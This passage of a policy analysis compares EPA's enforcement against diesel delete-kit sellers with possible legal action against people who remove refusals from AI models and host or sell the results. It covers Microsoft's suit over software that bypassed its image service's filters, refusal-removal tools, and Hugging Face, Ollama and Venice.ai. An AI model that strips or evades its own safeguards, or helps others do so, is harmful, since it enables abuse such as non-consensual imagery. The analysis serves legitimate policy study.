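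Another remedy is to test the flagged cases again. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a second test of equal quality would leave 81 correct flags and about 40 wrong ones, raising the share of correct flags from 4 percent to 67 percent. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. A novelist who asks a chatbot how a character might poison someone could easily set off two classifiers trained on similar examples, so a person should do the second check, or it should use a different kind of evidence.

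Testing also works better where tampering is common. When 10a Labs searched for words such as "uncensored", about 70 percent of the repositories it found were relevant. If 70 percent of tested models had been tampered with, the same imperfect test would be right about 99 percent of the time. But people can evade the search by giving an altered model an innocent name, just as truck owners ask for "diet plans" when they want a delete.

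## Suing makers and sellers

EPA has rarely used the methods that could identify individual deleted trucks. Most of its tampering cases have been against companies that make, distribute and install the parts.

### Why EPA left most owners alone

Since 1990, an owner who deletes a truck has violated part (A) of the ban, and EPA could fine them. To win, EPA would have to show who removed the controls. Federal law does not forbid driving a truck that somebody else deleted, so a second-hand buyer could blame the previous owner. Much of the evidence would be in private garages.

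There are also far too many owners to sue one at a time. EPA finished 172 civil cases in fiscal years 2020 to 2023, or 43 a year, according to its *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*. At that pace, suing the owners of 550,000 pickups would take almost 13,000 years. A single case against a manufacturer can cover tens of thousands of devices.

EPA says it focuses on the supply of delete kits, and that states complement this work by trying to reduce demand. States can also act against people who drive tampered trucks, but the Clean Air Act does not let EPA delegate its own enforcement to them. States help voluntarily and under their own laws, and some told the EPA Office of Inspector General that they lacked the legal authority to do so.

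EPA has pursued some commercial owners. Its public list, *2021 Clean Air Act Vehicle and Engine Enforcement Case Resolutions*, includes trucking companies, a farm and a potato company alongside the tuning shops. A business with a fleet is easier to investigate than a family with one pickup, because it has maintenance records and employees who may talk.

### How a case runs

EPA often begins with an information request, a letter that requires a company to say what it sells, how the products work and how many it has sold. Rudy's Performance Parts, a North Carolina dealer, did not provide everything EPA asked for, and the government treated that as a separate violation, according to EPA's *Rudy’s Performance Parts, Inc., and Aaron Rudolf Clean Air Act Settlement*.

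Investigators may also buy the product, as EPA's contractor did in 2013, and test it in a laboratory to show that defeating a control is a principal effect. If the evidence is strong enough, EPA sends a notice of violation describing what it believes the company did, and the two sides start to negotiate.

Nearly all cases end in a settlement. EPA can settle smaller ones itself through an administrative order. For larger ones, the Justice Department files a complaint in federal court with a proposed consent decree, a settlement that a judge can enforce. The public usually has 30 days to comment before the judge decides whether to approve it. A company that ignores the government can lose by default.

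A case can take years. Xtreme Diesel Performance (XDP), a New Jersey seller, settled in September 2021 over sales made between January 2015 and May 2017. Rudy's settled in 2024 over sales from 2014 to 2019. A court can order a company to stop selling during the case, but EPA obtained its first such order against a defeat-device company only in the fiscal years 2020 to 2022, according to *Response to the Office of Inspector General Report* (2023) by Lawrence Starfield, then EPA's acting head of enforcement.

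The decree with Advanced Flow Engineering, a California maker of exhaust parts, is typical. EPA's *Advanced Flow Engineering, Inc., Clean Air Act Settlement* lists its terms. The company had to stop selling at least 554 products, destroy its stock in phases, refuse warranty claims, end technical support and tell known customers about the settlement. It also agreed not to own a share in any business that it knew sold such products. That last term matters because a closed shop can reopen under another name.

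The products already on customers' trucks stayed there. A 2013 settlement required Edge Products, a Utah tuner maker, to offer to buy its devices back. EPA lists no buyback requirement for Advanced Flow Engineering, XDP or Rudy's.

### What sellers paid

In 2020, the maximum penalty under the Clean Air Act was $4,819 for every defeat device made, sold or installed, according to EPA's enforcement alert of that year. A manufacturer or dealer who tampered with a vehicle could owe up to $48,192 per vehicle, and anybody else up to $4,819. By January 2025, inflation adjustments had raised these figures to $5,911 and $59,114. *Diesel delete kits get a DOJ reprieve, not a green light* (2026), from the truckers' magazine Land Line, still gives older, rounded figures of $4,500 and $45,000, in line with outdated numbers on EPA's *Clean Air Act Vehicle and Engine Enforcement Case Resolutions*.

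Advanced Flow Engineering made, sold or offered at least 63,000 defeat devices between 2014 and 2021. At $4,819 each, the maximum penalty would be about $304 million, though the true figure is somewhat smaller because devices sold before November 2015 had a lower maximum. The company paid $250,000, or about $4 per device, less than 0.1% of the maximum.

Other sellers paid anywhere from under $1 to about $55 per device, and none in the table came close to the maximum.

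| Company and year of settlement | Devices | Civil penalty | Penalty per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Products (2013) | over 9,000 | $500,000 | about $55 |
| Derive Systems (2018) | about 363,000 | $300,000 | $0.83 |
| Diesel Power Products (2020) | 5,663 | $50,800 | $9 |
| Alligator Diesel Performance (2020) | 31,543 | $90,000 | $2.85 |
| Deviant Race Parts (2020) | 34,915 | $40,000 | $1.15 |
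| Advanced Flow Engineering (2021) | 63,000 | $250,000 | $4 |
| XDP (2021) | 27,000 | $1,125,000 | $42 |
| Rudy's (2024) | 250,000 | $7,000,000 | $28 |

These counts mix products of very different value. Edge sold tuners for diesel trucks, while Deviant mainly sold parts for removing exhaust recirculation. The case cost Derive more than its penalty, because it also agreed to spend about $6.25 million on making its products comply.

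EPA attributes most of the low penalties to the companies' inability to pay more. *Xtreme Diesel Performance, LLC, Clean Air Act Settlement* (EPA, 2021) gives this reason for XDP, and EPA says much the same of Rudy's and Advanced Flow Engineering. In the three 2020 cases, all against sellers in Washington State and Idaho, EPA (2020) reduced each penalty so that the company could pay and stay in business. Alligator and Deviant had the same owners and premises. *EPA Highlights Enforcement Actions* says that KT Performance paid only $52,284 in 2018 because it could not afford more.

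EPA was following the Clean Air Act, which requires the agency and the courts to consider the seriousness of the violation, the profit from it, and how a penalty would affect the violator's ability to continue in business. A company that has already spent its profits therefore has a good argument for a small penalty.

Courts have sometimes been harsher. In 2022 a court ordered DieselOps and Orion Diesel to pay $10 million, according to Autobody News' *EPA Targeting Companies for Bypassing Vehicle Emission Controls*. The court also permanently barred both companies from selling defeat devices, according to Overdrive's *EPA cracks down on emission system defeat devices*. The government may never collect the $10 million.

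Criminal cases can lead to personal punishment for a business's owners. Three co-owners of Arm Rippin Toys, a repair shop in Anchorage, Alaska, pleaded guilty after removing emissions controls from at least 37 vehicles between July 2019 and September 2020. The shop took in about $100,000 for this work, or roughly $2,700 per vehicle. By November 2022 a judge had sentenced two of the three to five years' probation, 180 hours of community service and a $66,000 fine each, according to the Department of Justice's *Co-Owners of Arm Rippin Toys Plead Guilty to Clean Air Act Violation* (2022).

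Their two fines came to $132,000, more than the shop had earned from the deletes. That is about $3,600 per vehicle, some 900 times what Advanced Flow Engineering paid per device. Relative to its sales, a small shop that deleted a few dozen trucks was punished far more heavily than a manufacturer whose parts went onto tens of thousands.

EPA completed 17 criminal cases in fiscal years 2020 to 2023, resulting in $5.6 million in penalties and a total of 54 months in prison. The Justice Department stopped bringing such charges in January 2026.

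### Counting the cases

EPA's total of 172 civil cases doesn't match the yearly numbers in the trade press. Land Line reported 42 cases in 2021, 33 in 2022, 30 in 2023 and 17 in 2024, and an average of 38 a year during President Trump's first term. The magazine presumably got the four yearly figures from EPA's public lists, which have the same number of entries for those years.

The lists cover every kind of vehicle and engine case, while the 172 cases are all about defeat devices and tampering. The 2021 list, for example, includes a case against Toyota for reporting defects late, and EPA's *2020 Clean Air Act Vehicle and Engine Enforcement Case Resolutions* includes one against Daimler, which EPA had accused of cheating on its new cars. The table compares the two counts.

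| Fiscal year | EPA's count of tampering and defeat-device cases | Entries on EPA's public list |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 31 | 39 |
| 2021 | about 62 | 42 |
| 2022 | 41 | 33 |
| 2023 | 38 | 30 |
| Total | 172 | 144 |

The 2020 count comes from EPA's annual results, in which EPA called it a record at the time. The 2022 figure comes from a statement quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *Another OIG Fly in EPA's Ointment*. The 2021 figure is 172 minus the counts for the other three years. It fits Starfield's statement that EPA resolved over 130 cases from 2020 to 2022, and what EPA told the inspector general about a record year in 2021.

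The public lists must therefore omit at least 28 of the 172 cases, unless some entries cover more than one. EPA's own count better measures how many sellers it pursued, but outsiders cannot check it case by case. Land Line's figures may still show the trend, because the lists got shorter every year after 2021. The average of 38 for the first Trump term is harder to interpret, because nobody has separated the defeat-device cases from the rest.

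EPA's civil penalties for the four years totaled $55.5 million, an average of about $323,000 per case. Starfield reports that the cases from 2020 to 2022 covered over 539,000 violations and brought in over $49.5 million, or about $92 per violation.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

A seller who cares only about money will keep selling defeat devices as long as the profit exceeds the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the penalty. If the chance is one in ten, the penalty has to be at least ten times the profit to deter the seller.

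Rudy's sold nearly 44,000 imitation tuners for about $750 each. If the profit was 30 percent, or $225 per tuner, a roughly 1-in-21 chance of the 2020 maximum penalty of $4,819 would wipe out the expected profit. But at the average penalty of $92 per violation, selling the tuner would be profitable even if the seller were certain to be caught. The average for tuners alone may be higher, because the $92 also covers cheap pipes and plates.

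The result is similar for the business as a whole. Rudy's took in about $33 million from those tuners. The company and its owner, Aaron Rudolf, paid a combined $10 million in civil and criminal penalties, which a 30 percent profit margin on the tuners would have roughly covered. They also had several years' use of the money, because the civil part was due in four payments over three years, beginning long after most of the sales.

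The chance of being caught is unknown because nobody knows how many sellers there are. If there were 2,000 manufacturers, dealers and shops, 43 cases a year would give each about a 2 percent annual chance of being caught, or about 10 percent over five years. Under those assumptions, a penalty would need to be about ten times the five-year profit to cancel out the expected gain.

Penalties that large may be more than a company can pay. Economists call a defendant whose assets are smaller than its liability "judgment-proof", and raising the penalty beyond those assets has no further effect. The government can put more assets at stake by pursuing owners personally, as it did with Rudolf and in Anchorage, and the threat of prison can work even on people who could not pay a fine. Raising the chance of being caught also helps, which is a reason to bring many quick, modest cases rather than a few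 large ones.

This calculation leaves out costs that may matter more to a seller than the fine. Legal fees can exceed a small penalty. A company under a consent decree also loses all future profit from the banned products, and Advanced Flow Engineering had been selling about 12,000 of them a year. For a company like that, with a large business in legal products, the decree is probably a heavier punishment than the fine. A seller that offers only delete tunes has less to lose and may prefer to close and start again.

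### Whether tampering fell

EPA made stopping defeat devices a national enforcement priority in fiscal year 2020, with a plan containing 40 measures of progress. Its inspector general reviewed the 25 due in fiscal year 2021 and found that 16 were either unmet or too vague to judge, although EPA officials believed they had met them all. The pandemic caused some of the failures by preventing in-person training. The more serious problem was that the plan had no numbers for judging whether the manufacture, sale or use of defeat devices had fallen.

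EPA told the inspector general that the effect of enforcement is hard to measure. Starfield nevertheless complained in his formal reply of March 2023 that the report had neglected "the deterrence achieved". As evidence he listed cases, penalties and violations, which show how much enforcement EPA did but not whether it deterred the sellers it did not catch.

In May 2023 the inspector general accepted a new measure, under which EPA would compare the pounds of pollution its cases prevented each year with the year before (O'Donnell, 2023, *Response to Planned Corrective Actions*). It is a poor measure of deterrence. The prevented pollution is an estimate for the companies EPA has sued, so it rises when the agency brings more cases and falls when it brings fewer, whatever happens to the market. If enforcement worked so well that sellers quit before EPA reached them, the figure would go down.

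These estimates also assume that customers who can no longer buy from one company won't buy from another. For example, EPA expected the decree against Advanced Flow Engineering to prevent 830 tons of NOx a year by removing 12,000 products from sale.

The comparison was due in November 2024, more than a year after the campaign ended. EPA returned defeat devices to its ordinary workload at the end of fiscal year 2023, citing significant progress. The parts industry's trade association credited its members' commitment to compliance in SEMA News' *Aftermarket Defeat Devices Removed From EPA's Top Enforcement Priorities List*. Neither EPA nor the association had a measurement of tampering to support its claim.

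Indirect evidence is mixed. Sellers became more discreet, so selling openly had evidently become riskier. But according to prosecutors, one group of online businesses kept selling until 2023, and teenagers were reselling tune files for $150, which does not suggest that tunes had become scarce.

No independent study appears to have compared tampering before and after 2020. Gary Bishop's roadside measurements were local and were not designed to test enforcement. EPA could have made the comparison by repeating the surprise inspections it ran until 1990, once at the start of the campaign and once at the end. It could also have tracked the price of tunes, which a real shortage should have raised.

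In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told EPA to consider making civil tampering cases a lower priority, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Presidential Memorandum and EPA Guidance on Vehicle Tampering* (2026). This retreat from enforcement offers another chance to measure whether such cases deter deletes. If deletes now rise sharply, the earlier cases probably did deter some, but it will be hard to tell without a count from before the change.

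### Who the defendants would be in AI

Uncensored models also have suppliers, some of whom fill the same roles as delete-kit suppliers. The table matches each kind of diesel defendant with the nearest AI equivalent.

| Diesel trade | AI equivalent | Usually paid? | What a successful case would achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuner or tune maker | Author of a tool that removes refusals | No | Ends updates, but existing copies still work |
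| Distributor | Redistributor of altered models | No | Closes one source of the files |
| Repair shop | Paid service that runs an altered model | Yes | Cuts off all its customers at once |

The diesel cases rested on a statute, but most of these AI cases would have no comparable one, because no general American law forbids removing a model's refusals or publishing the result. Until a legislature passes one, plaintiffs have to rely on laws written for other purposes, such as those on hacking, contracts or consumer protection.

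A developer of open-weight models could try contract law. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids certain uses, so Meta could sue someone who broke its terms. But many popular models come with licences such as Apache 2.0, which let anyone modify the model for almost any purpose, so their developers have given up that claim.

### Microsoft's case

The closest AI equivalent to suing a tune maker is a lawsuit Microsoft filed in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024 against ten people it had not yet identified. Microsoft alleged that they used access keys stolen from customers to get into its hosted AI service, which included an OpenAI image generator. It also alleged that they built software to get around the service's filters and resold access, with instructions. The buyers made sexual images of celebrities and others without their consent.

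Microsoft discovered the scheme in July 2024. It cancelled the stolen keys, strengthened its safeguards, and won court permission to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had identified two more people in the United States, but withheld their names because of a criminal investigation. According to Microsoft, members of the group reacted to the seizure by blaming one another, and some wrote to its lawyers accusing others.

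Like EPA, the company went after those who made and sold the means of getting around a safeguard and left most users alone. It had better evidence than EPA usually has, because the requests had passed through its own computers.

The stolen keys made Microsoft's lawsuit much easier. Microsoft could rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, because the defendants had no right to be in the system. It also cited section 1201, the copyright law on digital locks, which fits a hosted service better than a downloaded model because the service is locked. Someone who sold only jailbreak prompts, for customers to use on their own accounts, would be much harder to sue, because the customers would be breaking their contracts with the company but the seller might not have one.

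The case also depended on a plaintiff with money and a reason to sue. Microsoft had a reason because people were using a service with its name on it to make abusive images. When somebody alters an open-weight model, the developer may lose nothing, and the people harmed may never learn which model was involved. Public enforcement exists partly for situations like this, where the harm falls on strangers who could not sue.

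### Free files, foreign authors and free speech

Per-device penalties would be absurd for free software. The models that Lin and colleagues found averaged 15,461 downloads each. If every download counted as a sale at $4,819, the publisher of an average model would owe about $75 million for software that earned nothing. A court would reduce the penalty to what the publisher could pay, as EPA did with the parts companies, but then the number of downloads would not affect the amount.

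A hobbyist may still be easier to deter than a business. Hobbyists make no profit, so even a small risk of a modest fine could outweigh the satisfaction of publishing. Many would probably stop after a letter from a lawyer. But somebody else can take over with almost no effort or expense, and the files already published keep working.

Foreign authors are harder to reach. EPA's public lists include a few Chinese trading companies, but American customs officers can seize their physical goods. A model file doesn't go through customs. Of the four people Microsoft named, the one in Iran is very unlikely to pay an American judgment. The website was still within reach because its address ended in .net, and an American company runs that registry.

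The defendant may also argue that publishing code is speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. The best-known test of this argument concerned DeCSS, a program that broke the encryption on DVDs. Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and others published it for free in 1999. Film studios then used section 1201 to sue the publisher of an American hacker magazine that had posted the program on its website. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that computer code is speech but upheld the order to take the program down, because the law was aimed at what the program did and not at any idea it expressed.

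A carefully written ban on tools for removing AI safeguards could rely on that reasoning. The ban would be harder to defend if it covered papers explaining how removal works, or if it singled out models for the opinions they express. Courts have not settled whether a model's weights count as speech. The claim may be weaker for weights than for source code, because people can read source code but cannot read billions of numbers.

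DeCSS also shows that winning in court may not stop a tool from spreading. The studios got their order, but opponents copied the program onto other sites and printed it on T-shirts. A Norwegian court acquitted Johansen in 2003, and software for copying DVDs remained easy to find.

### Sellers a case could still reach

Paid services are the best targets for lawsuits because they have customers, bank accounts and usually a website they want people to find. In August 2024, for example, San Francisco's city attorney used state consumer-protection law, among other laws, to sue the operators of 16 websites that used AI to make fake nude pictures of real people. By mid-2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked users in California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000.

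In that case, the city attorney did not have to prove tampering, because the objection was to what the services sold, whether or not the model behind them had ever had a safeguard. This approach has a considerable advantage over a ban copied from the Clean Air Act, at least for harms as easy to recognize as these pictures. It would not work against a general chatbot that answers dangerous questions along with ordinary ones.

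Unpaid publishers who work on a large scale are the next best targets. Much of the supply depends on three redistributors and one free tool, so suing a handful of people could disrupt a good part of it, at least for a while. But the biggest publishers may be the least suitable defendants, because a court would have to decide whether a redistributor that mostly repackages ordinary models is liable for the few percent that are uncensored. Suing the many people who have each published a single model would be as impractical as suing individual truck owners.

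The deterrence calculation also works better for paid services than for hobbyists. Suppose a site has 14,000 subscribers, about the size of one that Lin and colleagues describe. If each pays $10 a month, the site takes in about $1.7 million a year. If half of that is profit and the chance of a case is one in five each year, a penalty has to exceed $4.2 million to make the business unattractive. The site may not have that much money, and then the order to shut down would matter more than the fine. A regulator could ask the site for its subscriber and payment records, as EPA asks a parts company for its sales, and base the penalty on the number of paying customers.

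## Hosting sites and marketplaces

Many sellers of delete parts, and almost everyone who publishes an uncensored model, rely on someone else's website to reach people. If a regulator could hold the website responsible, it would not have to find each seller. The US government tried this with eBay and lost in 2024. It also sued EZ Lynk, which ran an online store for tunes, and won an appeal in 2025, but it dropped the case a year later.

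### What Section 230 protects

Both companies relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law that generally protects online services from liability for information supplied by others. The protection applies if the defendant provides or uses an online service, the lawsuit concerns information that somebody else provided, and the lawsuit treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that information. Quoting an earlier decision, the Second Circuit explained that the law exists because services cannot check millions of postings and might allow far fewer if people could sue them over any posting.

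A company loses this protection if it "directly and materially" contributed to whatever made the content unlawful. Running the site is not enough. Courts denied protection to a company that paid researchers to obtain confidential phone records and then sold the records. They also denied it to an advertising network that recruited and paid marketers who used fake news sites, and that advised those marketers on what to edit.

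The law professor Goldman writes in *eBay Isn't Liable for Merchants' Sales of Items That Violate Environmental Laws* that Section 230 would not have applied if the government had brought a criminal case against eBay. But the Justice Department ended criminal tampering cases in January 2026 and left civil penalties available, according to CDLLife's *DOJ will no longer pursue criminal charges for diesel deletes and tunes* (2026). The remaining civil cases are the kind that Section 230 can block.

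### Why eBay was not the seller

The Justice Department sued eBay in September 2023, after the EPA counted at least 343,011 defeat devices listed on the site. The government treated each device as a separate violation, so at the 2020 maximum of $4,819 per device, the penalty could have reached about $1.65 billion. The suit also covered at least 23,000 pesticide products and more than 5,600 paint removers containing methylene chloride, a toxic solvent.

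In *United States v. eBay Inc.* (2024), federal judge Merchant dismissed the whole suit before trial. Part (B) of the ban covers people who make, sell, offer to sell or install a defeat device, so the government had to show that eBay did one of these things or caused somebody else to. The government argued that selling means exchanging something for money, and that eBay did this because buyers now pay eBay instead of the person who listed the part. Merchant decided that a company must possess or own an item to sell it. eBay does neither, and its user agreement states that the people who list goods are not its agents. Merchant relied partly on an earlier case in which the jeweler Tiffany failed to hold eBay responsible for counterfeits that others sold there.

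The government also argued that eBay caused the sales by helping people write listings, steering shoppers towards products, and sending them advertisements and coupons. Judge Merchant answered that these services explain why someone sells defeat devices on eBay, but not why they sell them at all. The judge compared eBay to Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, which had won a suit over discriminatory housing advertisements partly because it had not encouraged them, for example by charging less for them. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a small seller who can find buyers only through eBay might not be in the business without it.

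Section 230 was a separate ground for dismissal. The government argued that eBay controlled every aspect of each transaction, so the sales were eBay's own. Judge Merchant held that automatic emails and payment software are neutral and do not contribute to what makes a product unlawful.

Section 230 mattered most for the paint removers. The rules on them cover anyone who introduces the product into commerce, which is broader than selling, and the National Law Review reports that the judge found the government's claim on this point adequate. Section 230 still barred the claim. On that reasoning, Congress would have to change Section 230, as well as add a word such as "distribute" to the Clean Air Act, to make marketplaces liable for defeat devices.

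Physical possession can still affect a marketplace's liability. In July 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission ruled that Amazon was the distributor of more than 400,000 hazardous products that it had stored and shipped for other companies, although it never owned them. Goldman considers this consistent with the eBay ruling, because Amazon had the goods in its warehouses, but he is not sure the order would survive a Section 230 defense in court.

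The government appealed the eBay ruling. In February 2025 it asked for more time because the new acting Solicitor General, who decides which appeals the government pursues, had not yet approved this one. It withdrew the appeal on 24 April 2025, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *EPA Drops Suit Against eBay* (2025). The ruling stands, but it is one trial judge's opinion and other courts need not follow it.

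### How the EZ Lynk case differed

EZ Lynk sold a device that plugs into a truck's diagnostic port, along with a phone app and cloud storage. Independent tuners wrote tunes with EZ Lynk's free software and stored them in the cloud, and drivers loaded them through the app. The government sued in March 2021, alleging that many of these were delete tunes. In 2024 a trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230 because other people had written the tunes. The Second Circuit revived it on 20 August 2025.

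The judges also rejected each of EZ Lynk's arguments that the Clean Air Act did not cover its product. They classed the device as a "part or component", not a mere accessory. EZ Lynk had called it a "tool", which it said was a separate term in another section of the Act, but that section does not contain the word.

EZ Lynk argued that defeating emissions controls was not "a principal effect" of its device, because the device does nothing to a truck's emissions until somebody loads a tune. The judges looked instead at what customers did with the whole system. In the last three months of 2017, the government had found more than 50 advertisements, in over 20 states, for vehicles whose emissions controls had been deleted using EZ Lynk. Other businesses, including a repair shop owned by one of EZ Lynk's founders, sold the device bundled with delete tunes for $1,349 or more. The government also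 cited hundreds of posts and several videos in which owners described their deletes. This evidence does not show what share of customers used the product for deletes.

The evidence that EZ Lynk knew about the deletes came mainly from a Facebook group it ran for its customers. The government alleged that support staff used the group to help drivers who had trouble installing delete tunes. One of those drivers wrote back, "I love the way my truck is now being deleted!" Employees also clicked "like" or "love" on posts about successful deletes. EZ Lynk objected that what junior employees knew should not count as the company's knowledge. The judges applied the usual rule that a company knows what its employees learn in doing their jobs.

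A company that told its support staff not to read such posts would have a poor defense under the Clean Air Act, because the ban also covers sellers who should have known.

In their Section 230 analysis, the judges assumed, without deciding, that a tune counts as "information" and that the lawsuit treated EZ Lynk as its publisher. Two other federal appeals courts have held that "information" covers software. The deciding question was whether EZ Lynk had directly and materially contributed to the delete tunes.

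The government alleged that EZ Lynk had worked with PPEI, the Louisiana tuning company that later pleaded guilty over defeat devices, about two years before the product's launch in 2016. It also alleged that EZ Lynk gave PPEI another preview before releasing a new version in 2018, that the two companies ran the Facebook group together, and that EZ Lynk had collaborated with a second maker of delete tunes, GDP Tuning, before the 2016 launch. The judges inferred from these allegations that EZ Lynk had recruited delete-tune makers and helped ensure that their products would work on its system, which would mean it was not a neutral intermediary.

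The court was ruling on the complaint, so it had to accept the government's allegations as true and draw reasonable inferences in the government's favor. The judges stressed in two footnotes that evidence might later refute the allegations.

The two sides filed jointly to dismiss the case on 10 July 2026, so no court will weigh that evidence. Pickup Truck Talk points out that no court ever found that EZ Lynk had violated the Clean Air Act. EZ Lynk called the outcome a victory for drivers, customer privacy and the right to repair. The Second Circuit's reading of the law still binds federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, including the court that ruled for eBay.

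### Objections to the ruling

EZ Lynk mainly objected that it had made a wireless connector and an app and, according to its brief as quoted by Sidley, "neither creates nor sells any content". The government replied that it was suing EZ Lynk as a manufacturer and seller, not as a publisher. The judges did not need to rely on this argument, which is stronger against EZ Lynk than it would have been against eBay because EZ Lynk designed and sold the device that put the tunes on the trucks.

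EZ Lynk also objected to the delay, arguing that judges should decide Section 230 defenses as early as possible because Congress wanted to spare online services long and expensive lawsuits. The government answered that a defendant has to prove this defense, and both sides agreed that a judge can dismiss a case at the start only if the complaint shows that the defense applies. EZ Lynk's objection has some force, because the case went on to last more than five years and the government demanded the identities of at least 100,000 customers before it gave up.

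Six organizations filed a brief supporting EZ Lynk. They were the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, and five groups that represent or promote technology businesses: NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, Engine Advocacy, the Consumer Technology Association and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The case mattered to them because many businesses besides tuning companies distribute software that others wrote.

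Goldman, in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, similarly objects that the ruling could cover any app store. Apple and Google also give developers technical specifications and check that their apps work. If that makes a store a contributor to its apps, no store is neutral toward an unlawful app. Goldman suspects the judges were reacting to defeat devices in particular and did not mean to endanger all app stores, but considers their reasoning careless enough to help future plaintiffs.

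This criticism is at least partly right. The judges treated EZ Lynk's early work with PPEI as evidence that the company wanted delete tunes, but PPEI also made lawful tunes, so the work may have concerned tuning in general. The help that EZ Lynk's staff gave to owners of deleted trucks is better evidence of the company's attitude, though it came after someone else had written the tunes. A clearer test would be whether the company helped with the feature that made the product unlawful. Helping to hide a missing filter from the diagnostics would meet that test, but helping a tuner connect to the cloud would not.

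### Three kinds of AI host

Uncensored models are generally legal in the United States, so a company that distributes one does not yet need Section 230's protection. If Congress banned such models in terms like those of part (B), extended the ban to anyone who provides them, and left Section 230 unchanged, a host's liability would depend on what it had done to help.

Hugging Face, a general model-hosting site, stores millions of models and other files uploaded by its users, and only a small share of them are uncensored. It resembles eBay in most ways, but unlike eBay it possesses the goods, because it keeps the files on computers it controls. A ban on providing uncensored models would therefore cover Hugging Face more easily than the word "sell" covered eBay. Its defense would be Section 230.

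A hosting site would not lose its Section 230 protection by learning that a particular model is uncensored. The Second Circuit counted EZ Lynk's knowledge toward the Clean Air Act claim, not against its Section 230 defense, and noted that leaving other people's content online is central to publishing. Offering free tools that anyone can use would probably not remove the protection either. EZ Lynk gave tuners free software and storage, but the judges did not rely on that when they found that it had contributed to the content.

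Hugging Face would move closer to EZ Lynk's position if it asked particular people to produce uncensored models, gave them free computing time to do so, or set up a program with them to make the models work better on its site. The closest match to EZ Lynk's support desk would be Hugging Face staff helping users whose models still refused some requests.

The same reasoning could protect redistributors, because Section 230 covers users of a service as well as its provider. A redistributor who compresses an uncensored model makes a new file, but someone else removed the refusals. In a comparable case in Goldman's roundup, a Missouri state senator had reposted a false claim on X. Section 230 did not protect the comment the senator added, but Goldman treats the original post as someone else's content. A redistributor who blended in another model to make the answers more harmful would have a much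 weaker defense.

Ollama's software downloads and starts a model with a single command. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a study by 10a Labs, identified applications that use uncensored models. Of these, 43 percent mention Ollama in their documentation and 14 percent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Thirty percent of the applications use the same family of uncensored models, mainly because Ollama's registry includes it by default.

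Convenience alone should not make Ollama liable, since the same command works for every model on the list. How the registry chooses its models matters more. If it publishes whatever users upload, it resembles eBay. If its own staff select an uncensored model, package it and write its description, the listing is partly their own work. Ollama has done some of this. Its library has included models with "uncensored" in their names, and in August 2023 it published a blog post explaining how to run an uncensored version of Llama 2 and comparing its answers with those of the original. A plaintiff would call that encouragement. Ollama could reply that the post advertised a model others had already made, and that protection under Section 230 depends on who contributed to creating the model. The ruling in EZ Lynk leaves both arguments open.

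If the registry is the product, a plaintiff would also have to show that removing safeguards is one of its principal effects. The 43 percent figure would not show this, because it is a share of the applications that use uncensored models, not of all Ollama use. Most Ollama downloads may be ordinary models. A plaintiff would do better to sue over the individual listing, whose effect is obvious.

Venice.ai paid the creator of a popular family of uncensored models to make one from a Mistral model, and reported that the result refused only 2.2 percent of requests. Venice charges other businesses $0.20 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to one of its uncensored models.

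Venice's case is clearer than EZ Lynk's because Venice publicly commissioned the model, whereas the government had to infer from previews and a shared Facebook group that EZ Lynk recruited makers of delete tunes. The company most resembles the business that paid researchers for phone records. Section 230 would probably not protect Venice for that model or for copies it released.

Venice offers 144 models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If it only passed requests to an uncensored model that someone else had made and hosted, on the same terms as the other models, it could argue that it was a marketplace for that model. The argument would be weaker if Venice gave the model special treatment, such as default instructions never to refuse.

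### What hosts remove, and what happens next

Hugging Face bans some kinds of material, such as sexual content involving children, but it does not ban uncensored models as a class. A programmer used GitHub to publish the free tool that automates the removal of refusals. The companies accept such projects partly because the projects have legitimate uses, including research into how well safeguards work, and because the law gives the companies little reason to refuse them.

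Companies that hosting sites depend on can push them to tighten their rules. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for image-generating models, banned models made to depict real people. By July, users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The ban may still have reduced casual use, because many of the copies had vague names and were hard to find without help, but anyone who knew where to look could get them.

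The largest known disappearance of uncensored models from Hugging Face involves an account that had published 936 compressed copies, 11 percent of those 10a Labs counted. The account's profile and models disappeared after 10a Labs collected its data in early March 2026. 10a Labs gives no reason, and either Hugging Face or the owner may have closed the account, so the disappearance is not evidence of a policy.

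One removal can achieve little. About 89 percent of the compressed copies came from other accounts. The original models also stayed online unless their makers deleted them, so anyone could compress them again. 10a Labs writes that copies of the account's models are still in circulation, though it does not count them. It also notes that copies in the Ollama registry do not depend on Hugging Face.

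Removing the three largest redistributors at once would do more, since they made 4,205 of the 8,164 compressed copies. The average original would then have about 1.1 copies instead of 2.4, and many would have none. But this assumes nobody takes their place. The largest redistributor runs a public request system with around 3,000 discussions, so many users already know how to request a model in the format they want. Some of them could learn to do the conversion themselves, since the software is free.

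A host can make the biggest difference by removing models that its own service makes easy to use. If Ollama dropped the single family that runs 30 percent of the applications, 499 projects might stop working for new users until somebody changed a line of code or uploaded the model under another name. Anyone who had already downloaded the model would be unaffected. The removal would improve safety modestly with little burden on Ollama. It might deter people who lack the patience to look elsewhere, but it would do little to stop a determined criminal.

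### Rules that could reach a host

Recent cases about Airbnb suggest that a government may be able to regulate a marketplace despite Section 230 by regulating its transactions rather than its listings. New Orleans forbade Airbnb to collect a fee for booking an unregistered rental. In September 2025 a federal judge held that Section 230 did not apply, because the city was regulating only the booking and Airbnb remained free to publish any listing it liked. The judge acknowledged, however, that removing unregistered listings might be Airbnb's most effective way to comply. Goldman, who reports both this case and one in Nevada, responds to the New Orleans reasoning with "Oh come on." In the Nevada case, a judge had accepted Airbnb's Section 230 challenge in August 2025 to Clark County rules that required the company to check listings and deactivate unlawful ones.

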